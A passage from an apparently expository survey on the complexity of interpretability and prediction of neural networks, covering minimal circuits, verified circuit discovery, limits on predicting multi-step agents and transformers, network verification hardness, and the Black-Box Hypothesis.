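For input features, removing one at a time always gives a subset-minimal reason. The same procedure can fail for neurons because one neuron can cancel another. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with an input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden components:

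- v₁ = max(0, x)
- v₂ = max(0, x)
- v₃ = x
- output = v₁ − v₂ + v₃

The output is always x. Removing v₁ makes it 0, removing v₂ makes it 2x, and removing v₃ makes it 0. A greedy search therefore keeps all three, even though v₃ alone would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit locally minimal if removing any one component breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of components does. The circuit of all three components is locally minimal here but not subset-minimal, because removing v₁ and v₂ together leaves v₃, which still works on its own. In a network with 100 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about seven tests, while finding a locally minimal one can take about 5,000, because each removal may make another one possible and the search has to start again.

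Greedy removal finds a subset-minimal circuit with only one test per component if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity. The example lacks it, because v₃ alone gives the right output but v₁ and v₃ together give 2x.

One way to get monotonicity is to require the circuit to give nearly the right output for any values of the removed components that some allowed input could produce, not just when they are set to 0. Putting a component back then only replaces a range of possible values with one value from that range, which the test has already covered.

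The theorem also requires that any mixture of values the components can take separately be possible together. The example fails this condition because v₁ and v₂ are always equal. If we allowed every mixture anyway, v₁ could be 1 while v₂ was 0. The circuit {v₃} would then fail the test, and the smallest circuit would be all three components. Neurons that share inputs are usually correlated, so real networks probably meet the condition only approximately.

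### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit stays faithful when its input changes slightly. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance throughout a small neighbourhood of the given inputs.

They tested this on image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competitions. For MNIST, the components were neurons. For the other networks they were convolutional filters, which look for the same small pattern all over a picture. Each test had two versions of greedy removal, one that checked sampled inputs and one that asked the verifier. The table shows averages over 100 circuits per data set:

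| Pictures | Sampling: size and time | Sampled circuits faithful in the whole neighbourhood | Verifier: size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 filters, 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 filters, 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 neurons, 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons, 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters, 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 filters, 17 min |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 filters, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 filters, 3 min |

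All the circuits from the verifier were faithful throughout the neighbourhood, by construction. On every data set, fewer than half of the sampled circuits were, so the failures that verification prevents are common even for tiny changes to a picture. The verified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find.

The values given to the removed components also matter. Setting them to 0 is somewhat arbitrary, and many researchers use each component's average instead. Hadad and colleagues tested whether circuits stayed faithful when the removed components could take any values that came from a range of inputs. Depending on the data set, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros did, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages. Finding a circuit that provably passed took 3 to 90 minutes.

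Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets to find out how close these circuits are to the smallest possible. A blocking set is a group of components of which every faithful circuit contains at least one. In the two-neuron network, {a, b} is a blocking set because a circuit with neither neuron gives the wrong answer on the input 1. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains a component from every blocking set. The same relationship holds between sufficient and contrastive reasons.

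Their program searches for blocking sets with up to three components, then finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from each. The size of that set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some of the greedy circuits had that size, which proves that they were the smallest possible. The search is slow because 100 components form about 167,000 groups of up to three, and each group may need its own verification query.

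These proofs cover small neighbourhoods of particular pictures, so the circuits could still fail on other pictures. The method is also limited by the verifier, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Circuits in language models

Methods for large language models give up such guarantees to reduce computation. Neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers commonly replace them with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to represent the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features seem to correspond to a single concept, such as sport or a particular emotion.

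Finding circuits takes much more computation with larger dictionaries. If two places in a model have 16,000 features each, there are 256 million possible connections between them, and testing them separately would take one intervention each. A popular shortcut called EAP-ig uses gradients to estimate the effects of many connections at once. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), EAP-ig needs two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) for each text.

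Yin and colleagues propose CircuitLasso, a method that makes only one forward pass per text and no backward passes. It records the components' activations and predicts each one as a weighted sum of those in earlier layers. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to 0, and the connections with nonzero weights make up the circuit.

This regression has its own cost. Suppose we record d activations at each of L places in a model with S layers, each of which contains a feed-forward network f times as wide as its input. For texts much shorter than d tokens, the regression costs less than the extra passes of EAP-ig if the length of each text is more than

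L(L − 1) / (24 S (2 + f) √ε),

where ε measures how far the regression may stop from its best solution. With 12 layers, two places in each, f = 4 and ε = 0.0001, this comes to about 32 tokens. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the real break-even point could be quite different. The regression also becomes more expensive as we add places, because its cost grows with the number of pairs of places.

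Yin and colleagues report that, on a benchmark with 16 artificial tasks and one real one, CircuitLasso recovered circuits about as accurately as the best methods that intervene on the model, and used much less computation. They also applied it to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, far more than any verifier in the competition could handle.

CircuitLasso can be this fast because it solves an easier problem. It finds which activations help predict which others, which isn't the same as finding a set of components that would produce the behaviour without the rest. If two neurons always have the same output, as a and b do, the penalty is the same whichever one the regression relies on, so the circuit might contain either or both. Yin and colleagues say that the method maps the strongest dependencies but doesn't recover the exact causal effect of each connection. They note that methods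 that optimize faithfulness directly offer guarantees that theirs doesn't.

### How well the theorems fit real circuits

In the theorems of Adolfi and colleagues, circuits consist of individual neurons. Defining circuits in terms of features instead doesn't avoid the worst-case hardness results, because a sparse autoencoder is itself a small neural network, and inserting one into a model produces another network in which the features are hidden neurons. The problem could become easier for typical models if their behaviours involve only a few features each, but nobody has proved this. Adolfi and colleagues defend neurons as a natural choice because other researchers recommend studying them one by one, and they suggest that future work could define queries in terms of more abstract mechanisms.

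Another limitation is that the theorems are about multilayer perceptrons, while modern language models are transformers. Adolfi and colleagues reply that transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results apply to searches for neuron-level circuits in them. This is a good answer for individual neurons, but many studies of transformers treat an entire attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in a text, as one component. GPT-2 small, a language model often used in such studies, has only 144 heads. They still have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, but we can conclude little about a problem of this size from a theorem about how difficulty grows with the number of neurons. The binary search for quasi-minimal circuits works unchanged on heads, since it only requires running the model with some components removed.

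The most serious objection is that the theorems are about the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues answer that worst-case analysis is the right place to start, because it shows which problems we can solve without assuming anything about the network. They also think experiments support their pessimism, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Hardness would explain these results, but so would a badly designed method or a behaviour that has no small circuit.

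Trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, and redundancy is one candidate. Suppose that 1,000 of a network's 10,000 hidden neurons do the same job, and any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour. A random selection of 50 neurons then has an over 99% chance of including at least one of them, so it is easy to find a fairly small sufficient circuit. But redundancy makes ablation harder, because stopping the behaviour would require finding and removing all 1,000 neurons.

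## Agents that act over many steps

An agent may make thousands of forward passes before it acts. A language model, for example, makes one pass for each token of reasoning it writes. If it has a billion weights and writes 10,000 tokens, a single decision takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations. Running such an agent takes a nontrivial amount of computation, so even a predictor who knows exactly what the agent will see has a reason to look for a faster method than running it.

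### Skipping ahead

Some agents allow enormous shortcuts. Suppose an agent's memory consists of ten numbers, and at each step it replaces every number with a weighted sum of all ten. Running it for 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, takes about 100 million multiplications. But two steps in a row are equivalent to one step with different weights, which we can find by multiplying the 10 × 10 table of weights by itself. Multiplying the result by itself gives the weights for four steps, and 20 rounds give the weights for all 2²⁰. Each round takes 1,000 multiplications, so this method takes about 20,000 in total. (With exact fractions, the numbers could also get longer in each round.)

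This works only because the update is linear. With ReLU neurons, different neurons may be active at each step, so two steps no longer combine into one step of the same kind. A particular ReLU network may have another shortcut, but no shortcut works for every agent.

The reason is the time hierarchy theorem, which states roughly that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. To see the idea of the proof, suppose a predictor could always work out in T/100 steps what any program would answer within T steps. We could then write a contrary program:

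1. Take the description of a program as input.
2. Run the predictor to find out what that program would answer within T steps if its input were its own description.
3. Give the opposite answer.

Now we give the contrary program its own description. The predictor takes only T/100 steps, so the contrary program has time to run it and then give the opposite answer. A player in Newcomb's problem who could run the being's prediction method quickly enough could make its prediction wrong in the same way.

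The full theorem also covers predictors designed for one particular program. For instance, there are yes-or-no problems that some program solves in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but that no program solves in n² steps. Even someone who understood the first program completely couldn't write a predictor for it that took n² steps and was always right. The theorem doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. However, it guarantees only that a faster predictor is wrong on some inputs, and these could be rare.

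The theorem applies to neural networks because a small network can carry out any program if we repeatedly feed its outputs back in as inputs. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) construct such a network for every Turing machine, a simple idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Their ReLU networks have four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer, and the number of passes is proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. A general method for computing the result of many passes much faster than running them would therefore also work for computer programs, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

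### Using many processors

A predictor with many processors could try to finish sooner than the agent even if it does as much work. For example, adding a million numbers one at a time takes a million steps, but many processors can do it in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

Theorists doubt that this is possible for every computation. Their standard example is evaluating a logic circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, on known inputs. Working through the gates one by one takes polynomial time, so the problem is in P. It is also P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P.

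The proof turns a computation into a grid. The first row holds the computer's initial memory contents, and each later row holds the contents one step later. A few gates can compute each entry from nearby entries in the row above. Many processors can build this grid quickly, so if they could also evaluate it quickly, they could speed up any polynomial-time program. Here "quickly" means in a number of rounds that is at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Problems that can be solved this way form the class NC, which most theorists believe is smaller than P.

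ReLU networks can compute the gates. If x and y are 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is "x AND y", and 1 − x is "NOT x". Finding the output of a deep network on a known input is therefore also P-complete, so a predictor may have to compute the network's layers one after another.

### Predicting a transformer in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that one pass of an idealized transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that can have any number of inputs. These include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply and sort numbers, but theorists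 doubt that they can evaluate arbitrary circuits.

A transformer can do more if it writes a chain of thought, which is text that it produces before its answer and reads back as it goes. Merrill and Sabharwal show how its power depends on the length of the chain:

| Tokens of reasoning on an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
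| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, but none that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For the last row, the transformer imitates a Turing machine and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer's attention looks back for the last time the machine was there. (The construction needs a slightly unusual transformer, with a modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers.)

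If a single pass of some transformer could always predict the final answer of an agent that writes polynomially many tokens, every problem in P would be in TC⁰. A predictor for one agent that evaluates circuits would be enough for this result. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but if they were equal, a fixed number of parallel rounds could replace any polynomial-time computation.

Giving the predictor somewhat more computation wouldn't be enough either. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers given extra blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If they can also repeat their layers a number of times that grows like a power of log n, they can solve exactly those in NC. Under standard conjectures, transformers with a chain of thought can solve more problems than that.

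These results concern the worst case, but for at least one task, one-pass prediction fails on almost every input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem we can picture with a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 identical faces. There are 60 ways to turn it so that it fills the same space as before. An agent reads a random list of these turns and has to name the final position. This is easy if it writes down the position after every turn. But if a slightly strengthened form of a standard conjecture about TC⁰ is true, an agent limited to a fixed number of passes does not do noticeably better than guessing on long lists, so its accuracy is about 1/60.

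The proof converts any list of turns into a random one. We insert a random turn and its reverse between every two neighbouring turns, and add one random turn at each end. Merging each original turn with the new ones beside it gives a completely random list of the same length. We can recover the original answer by undoing the two turns added at the ends. If some method did better than guessing on random lists, we could apply it to many randomized versions of any list and work out the right answer from the results. The task is therefore hard on average if it is hard in the worst case.

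He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. With a chain of thought, the models scored 100% on lists of up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, the score fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Without a chain, a two-layer transformer could follow only about the first eight turns, a four-layer one about 30, and an eight-layer one about 110.

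Predictors of fixed depth fail at this task, but a parallel predictor whose depth grows with the list could still do it quickly. It could combine the turns in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing a list of 128 turns in seven rounds.

### Agents that settle early

A particular agent may still be easy to predict. It may decide in its first sentence and use the rest of its reasoning to justify that decision, or it may reason at length about a problem it could solve in one pass. He et al. replaced the reasoning of four open language models with filler, and the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems in MATH-500, a collection of mathematics questions.

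They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students:

| Reasoning kept | Correct answers | Correct answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model was right about as often as the answer had already appeared in its text, so making it guess earlier would have gained little. But someone reading the text as the model wrote it could often have stopped before the end.

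This is only indirect evidence about prediction, because the test measured whether the early answers were correct, not whether they matched the answers the model would eventually have given. A predictor who inspected the hidden neurons might also do better than the model's own early answer. A choice between one box and two may be settled much earlier than the answer to a competition problem.

### Verifying every starting point

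If the predictor is given only the range of situations the agent might start in, the predictor must determine whether any of them leads to a given action within T steps. Engineers have the same problem when a network controls a vehicle, because each of the network's outputs affects its next input.

The complexity of this problem depends on how we write down T. In unary, we write T marks, so 2²⁰ takes 1,048,576 marks, compared with 21 digits in binary. Theorists compare the work needed to solve a problem with the length of its description, so the same amount of work is far greater relative to that length when T is in binary.

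Bournez and colleagues prove that, for their repeated four-neuron-wide networks, the question is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary. NEXP is like NP, except that proofs can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. By the time hierarchy theorem, NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

Even running the network once from a known starting point takes T passes, which is exponential in the number of digits of T, so the binary result is much less severe than it sounds. The unary result better shows how much harder verification is than running the network. As with a single pass, a suitable starting point is a short proof of a yes answer, but finding one may take an exponential search.

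To prove hardness, they use the networks that carry out Turing machines. Like the narrow networks in *Fractal Gadgets*, these store a string of symbols in one number by using only the base-4 digits 1 and 3. The network's four numbers have the following roles:

- The first holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position.
- The second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape.
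- The third holds intermediate results.
- The fourth is a flag, which starts at 0 and rises permanently if the network reads a digit other than 1 or 3 or finds an invalid state.

To move along the tape, the network removes the leading digit from one number, multiplies the rest by 4, and attaches a digit to the front of the other number.

The input conditions fix the machine's initial state but not its tape. The output conditions require a particular final state and a flag of 0. Some starting point meets both sets of conditions within the time limit if and only if some tape makes the machine accept in time. Deciding whether such a tape exists is NP-complete or NEXP-complete, depending on how we write the limit. The network checks each digit just before using it, so the same network works for any number of steps.

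Approximating the answer is no easier in the worst case. Even if T is written in unary, it is NP-hard to estimate, with an error below 1/4, the smallest output over all starting points and all steps up to T.

### Ten neurons and a million steps

Suppose an agent's memory consists of the outputs of ten ReLUs, and each step feeds all ten outputs back into all ten neurons. The network has 100 weights, so a step takes about 200 operations. Running it for 2²⁰ steps takes about 210 million operations, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

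To cover every starting point, a verifier could treat the whole run as one network with 2²⁰ layers. This network has about 10.5 million ReLUs and therefore 2 to the power 10.5 million conceivable activation patterns, although a description of the problem would fit on a page. (The hardness theorem doesn't apply to this exact case. Its networks are only four neurons wide, but each step passes through many layers.)

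The problem becomes easy if we replace the ReLUs with neurons that output only 0 or 1. The memory then has only 1,024 possible states, so 1,024 passes are enough to build a table of the state that follows each one. Looking up each state's successor, then the successor of that, gives a table for two steps, and 20 rounds of this doubling give a table for 2²⁰ steps. This gives the final state for every starting point using 1,024 passes and about 40,000 lookups, while running the agent from one starting point would take about a million passes. But the table doubles in size with each extra neuron, so the method is infeasible for 100 neurons.

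Verification is also easy if the agent's starting state soon has little effect on its later states. Suppose all ten numbers stay between 0 and 1, and every step at least halves the largest difference between any two states. After 30 steps, the states reached from any two starting points differ by less than a billionth. The state after 2²⁰ steps is also the result of taking 30 steps from the agent's state 30 steps earlier. Computing 30 steps from any one starting point therefore predicts the state after 2²⁰ steps from every starting point to within a billionth.

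The hardness proof needs networks that magnify small differences, which they do by multiplying by 4. Bournez and colleagues believe the problem is no longer NEXP-complete for networks that never increase the distance between two states, but they have not proved it.

### Rounded numbers and long texts

Like the earlier proof for narrow networks, this one needs exact fractions, but a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 base-4 digits. Rounding makes the problem finite, but it is still not easy, because ten such numbers have up to 2³²⁰ possible states.

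Engineers often quantize a network, which means storing its numbers with few bits, such as eight. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) argued that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Quantized networks therefore seemed harder to verify than networks with exact numbers.

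*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the reachability question is still NP-complete for a network that is already quantized, even when the input and output conditions refer to individual bits. Quantization itself therefore isn't responsible for the added complexity. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard if it combines such conditions with a binary entry specifying how many bits each number should have. A 20-digit entry can then require arithmetic with about a million bits per number. As with the step limit, a short description can specify a very large computation, so the PSPACE-hardness result has little bearing on an eight-bit network.

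Long texts cause a similar difficulty for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and accept or reject it in one pass. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text up to a given length is NP-complete if the length is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary.

A transformer performs only a shallow computation in one pass, but the text it reads can contain the record of a long computation. The transformer only has to check that each part of the record follows from the part before, and it can check all the parts in parallel. Finding a text that it accepts can therefore be as hard as finding a computation that succeeds.

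In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) use such records to prove a still stronger result for transformers that work with a fixed number of bits and whose attention always selects a single position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. A transformer whose size is polynomial in n can have a shortest accepted text on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens long, which is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens for n = 10.

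These questions are undecidable for repeated networks when the number of steps is unlimited, and for transformers whose precision grows with the length of the text when that length is unlimited. This means no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

Real language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of this limit. If an agent's instructions and reasoning must fit within such a limit, an algorithm could in principle try every wording of Newcomb's problem, but there are far too many wordings to try in practice.

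## Whether a program's description reveals more than running it

Answering a question about a network by running it may require an exponential number of inputs, so the hardness theorems don't show that running a network is better than inspecting it. To compare the two, theorists ask which questions about a program are easier to answer for someone who can read it as well as run it.

Research on this question mostly concerns logic circuits. Since ReLU networks can simulate logic gates, a problem that is hard for logic circuits is also hard for ReLU networks. In this section, "circuit" means a logic circuit with a single output, not the kind studied in interpretability research.

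### A hidden input

A network with a single neuron can output 1 on one particular string of n bits and 0 on every other string. For the string 101, the neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). In general, the weight is 1 wherever the string has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0, so anyone who can see the weights can read the string from their signs. Someone who can only run the network has to guess, which takes about 6 × 10²⁹ runs on average for a 100-bit string.

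Deciding whether any n-bit string makes a network output 1 takes about as many runs as finding such a string. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) explain in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* why random choices don't help. Suppose a method can distinguish, with probability at least 2/3, a function that is always 0 from each function that is 1 on a single string. It must then try each string with probability at least 2/3, which takes at least ⅔ × 2ⁿ runs on average. Even a quantum computer needs on the order of 2^(n/2) runs, or about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit strings.

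The string isn't always this easy to read from the weights. A network built from a 3-SAT formula with exactly one solution can compute the same function as the single neuron, but finding the string from that network's weights means solving the formula. So how much a description reveals depends on how the program is written as well as what it computes.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Rice's theorem (1951) concerns programs that may run forever. It states that no algorithm can decide any property of what such programs compute, except trivial properties that all or none of them have. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar theorem about circuits. Some properties of circuits are easy to decide, so replacing "no algorithm" with "no fast algorithm" isn't enough. For example, one run shows whether a circuit outputs 0 when every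 input is 0.

But nobody needs to read the circuit to answer that question. Barak and colleagues therefore conjectured that reading a circuit never makes a hard question easy. Theorists now call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. In the version of Impagliazzo and colleagues, it states that the following are equivalent for any property of functions:

- A randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide the property from a circuit's description.
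- A randomized polynomial-time algorithm can decide it by running the circuit, if it also knows the number of inputs and an upper bound on the circuit's size.

Either algorithm may be wrong with probability at most 1/3. The second statement implies the first, since anyone who has the description can run the circuit. The size bound limits the second algorithm's running time, which must be polynomial in the size of the circuit. If a circuit has 2ⁿ gates, trying all 2ⁿ inputs takes polynomial time, so reading the description can make a large difference only for functions that small circuits can compute.

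The hypothesis covers only properties of the function a circuit computes, so two circuits with the same outputs must always get the same answer. Whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is such a property. Whether it has more than 1,000 gates is a property of the code, because adding two NOT gates in a row changes the number of gates without changing any output. A reader can count the gates, but running the circuit can't reveal their number, so the hypothesis would be trivially false if it included properties of the code. Which choices an agent would make is a property of the function, but whether a network contains a small group of neurons that produces a behaviour is a property of the code, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to it.

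Proving the hypothesis would also prove P ≠ NP. Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1, is NP-complete. Solving it by running the circuit takes exponentially many runs, so if the hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it from the description either. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, still described the hypothesis as a major open problem.

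### What a counterexample would imply

If Circuit-SAT is easy, the hypothesis is false, because Circuit-SAT is then a counterexample. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture the converse, that the hypothesis is false only if Circuit-SAT is easy, and they prove it for many possible counterexamples.

For instance, suppose a fast algorithm could tell from any circuit's description whether the circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. We could then find out whether a circuit C ever outputs 1:

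1. Use a standard randomized method to turn C into a short list of circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither do they. If C does, then with probability at least ½, some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. Pick some of the input bits at random and flip them in every circuit on the list, so that this one input is equally likely to be anywhere.
3. Combine each circuit on the list with the function x₁, which is 1 on exactly half of all inputs. The combined circuit outputs x₁ wherever the listed circuit outputs 0, and the opposite of x₁ wherever it outputs 1.
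4. Ask the fast algorithm whether any of the combined circuits outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs.

If C never outputs 1, every combined circuit outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs, so the answer is no. If some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input, that input has a 50% chance of turning a 0 into a 1, which makes the combined circuit output 1 on more than half of its inputs. So if C can output 1, the method detects this with probability at least a quarter, and 20 repetitions reduce the chance of missing it to about 0.3%.

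Similar arguments work for every non-trivial property that depends only on how many inputs produce a 1. So if Circuit-SAT is as hard as theorists believe, no algorithm can answer exact questions of this kind in polynomial time for every circuit, whether it reads the circuit or only runs it. Sampling, however, can quickly give approximate answers.

For other properties, Impagliazzo and colleagues need a function that has a fairly small circuit and is sensitive at exponentially many inputs, meaning that changing the function's value at any one of these inputs changes whether it has the property. If the property is also easy to decide from descriptions, then circuits of subexponential size can solve Circuit-SAT, which contradicts a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This result does not rule out other kinds of counterexample.

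### When reading is known to help

Barak and colleagues disproved a variant of their own conjecture in which the circuit is guaranteed to come from a special family. Their proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions). Anyone who has any efficient program for a function in their family can quickly reconstruct the original source code, but someone who can only run the program can't predict one particular bit of information about the code noticeably better than by guessing.

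The simplest version of the idea uses two programs. The first outputs a secret string b on a secret input a, and 0 on every other input. The second takes a program and outputs 1 if that program outputs b on input a, and 0 otherwise. Someone who has the first program's description can feed it to the second and get a 1, but someone who can only run the two programs has no description to feed in and will almost certainly see only 0s.

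Reading a program's description also helps when the program is very simple. A decision tree that tests each feature at most once on any path outputs yes on some input if and only if it has a leaf marked yes. Finding such a leaf takes one pass through the tree, while finding such an input by running the tree might take 2ⁿ attempts. Impagliazzo and colleagues note that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false for a slightly larger class of programs that includes these trees. For ReLU networks with few inputs and few layers, listing the linear regions likewise shows whether any input produces a yes.

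In the other direction, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some networks have behaviour that no efficient examination can detect.

Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for weak analysts, meaning circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. These analysts can't compute a string's parity, which is whether it has an odd number of 1s. Suppose one could decide some property that a circuit K has and a circuit that always outputs 0 lacks. For any string y, we can describe a circuit that computes the same function as K if y has an odd number of 1s and always outputs 0 otherwise. These descriptions differ only in the bits of y, so the analyst could compute the parity of y by deciding whether the described circuit has the property, which is impossible.

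These analysts therefore can't learn anything about a circuit's function from its description except the number of inputs. But they are too weak to run the circuits they read, so the theorem has little bearing on an inspector with an ordinary computer.

### How much can reading save?

The Black-Box Hypothesis allows for reading a program's description to make a problem much faster to solve, as long as an exponential problem doesn't become a polynomial one. For 3-SAT, reading the formula helps because each condition on three variables rules out one of their eight combinations. We can try the other seven, simplify the formula, and repeat. For n variables, this takes at most about 7 to the power n/3 attempts, or 1.91ⁿ, instead of 2ⁿ. With 100 variables, this is about 86 times faster than trying every combination.

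The saving shrinks as the conditions get longer. In k-SAT, each condition can involve up to k variables. If k = 10, the same method tries 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations for each group of 10 variables, which saves about 1% in total for 100 variables.

There are better methods, but the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that none stays much faster than exhaustive search as the conditions get longer. The hypothesis, as stated in *Self-Improvement for Circuit-Analysis Problems* (Williams, 2023), is that for every ε between 0 and 1, there is a k such that k-SAT with n variables takes at least 2 to the power (1 − ε)n steps. It implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, but whether the converse holds is an open problem.

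The strong hypothesis is also less secure than P ≠ NP. In a talk called *On the Strong Exponential*, Williams said he believes the hypothesis is false, which he called the minority opinion. He added that there is no chance of anyone proving him wrong in his lifetime.

Even the ordinary hypothesis limits what a quick reading can achieve. Suppose a circuit has a million gates but only 20 inputs. Trying all of the roughly one million input combinations takes about 10¹² gate evaluations, while reading the description once takes about a million steps. An ideal method of reading would always determine whether the circuit can output 1 in not much more time than a single run. For circuits with N gates and log₂ N inputs, it would take about N steps instead of N².

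Williams proves that this would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The argument uses the fast method repeatedly to improve itself:

1. Take a small circuit C with n inputs. Build a circuit D that receives the first half of C's inputs and tries every setting of the other half. D has about 2 to the power n/2 gates and n/2 inputs, so the fast method can analyse it in about 2 to the power n/2 steps. This solves the problem for C in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.
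2. Build a new D that receives only the first third of C's inputs and uses the method from step 1 on the rest. It has about 2 to the power n/3 gates and n/3 inputs, so analysing it takes about 2 to the power n/3 steps.
3. Repeat this to get exponents of n/4, n/5 and so on.

The exponent can be made as small a fraction of n as we like, which the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out. The theorem still holds for circuits with only ε log₂ N inputs, for any fixed ε > 0. If a circuit version of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method is much better than trying every input, even for these circuits.

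### Why small savings would matter

When *Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2010) appeared, nobody had found any improvement on exhaustive search for circuits in general. The paper showed that even a modest improvement would imply that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. It would be enough to solve Circuit-SAT, for circuits with n inputs and polynomially many gates, faster than exhaustive search by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial, such as n to the power log n. Theorists are confident that such problems exist in NEXP, but they have been unable to prove it for decades.

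The proof assumes the opposite, that polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, and derives a contradiction:

1. A yes answer to a problem in NEXP can have a proof about 2ⁿ bits long. Under the assumption, a small circuit can store this proof, in the sense that it outputs bit i when its input is i.
2. Checking the proof is like checking a solution to a 3-SAT formula with about 2ⁿ conditions. The formula is so regular that another small circuit can write out any condition from its number.
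3. Combine the two into a circuit that takes the number of a condition and outputs 1 if the proof breaks that condition. Because it takes only a condition number, it has just slightly more than n inputs.
4. The proof is valid if and only if this circuit never outputs 1. The improved algorithm can check this in less than 2ⁿ steps.

Every problem whose proofs take 2ⁿ steps to check would therefore also have proofs that can be checked in noticeably fewer steps. A version of the time hierarchy theorem shows that this is impossible.

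The theorem leaves open the possibility of small savings over exhaustive search. Williams soon found an algorithm that achieves them for a restricted class of fixed-depth circuits, and used it to prove that these circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP, settling a question that had been open for decades. The theorem also explains why it is so hard to beat exhaustive search by reading the description of a general circuit: finding a way to save even a little time would also establish a new limit on what such circuits can compute.

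Williams proves a similar result for estimating how often a circuit outputs 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 67 runs on random inputs are enough to estimate this frequency to within 1/6 with 95% confidence. Most theorists expect that a fast deterministic algorithm could produce an equally good estimate. But proving that one exists, or even that a deterministic algorithm beats exhaustive search by more than a polynomial factor, would again show that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits. No known deterministic method of analyzing a circuit's description is guaranteed to produce such an estimate as efficiently as running the circuit on random inputs.

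### The no-coincidence conjecture

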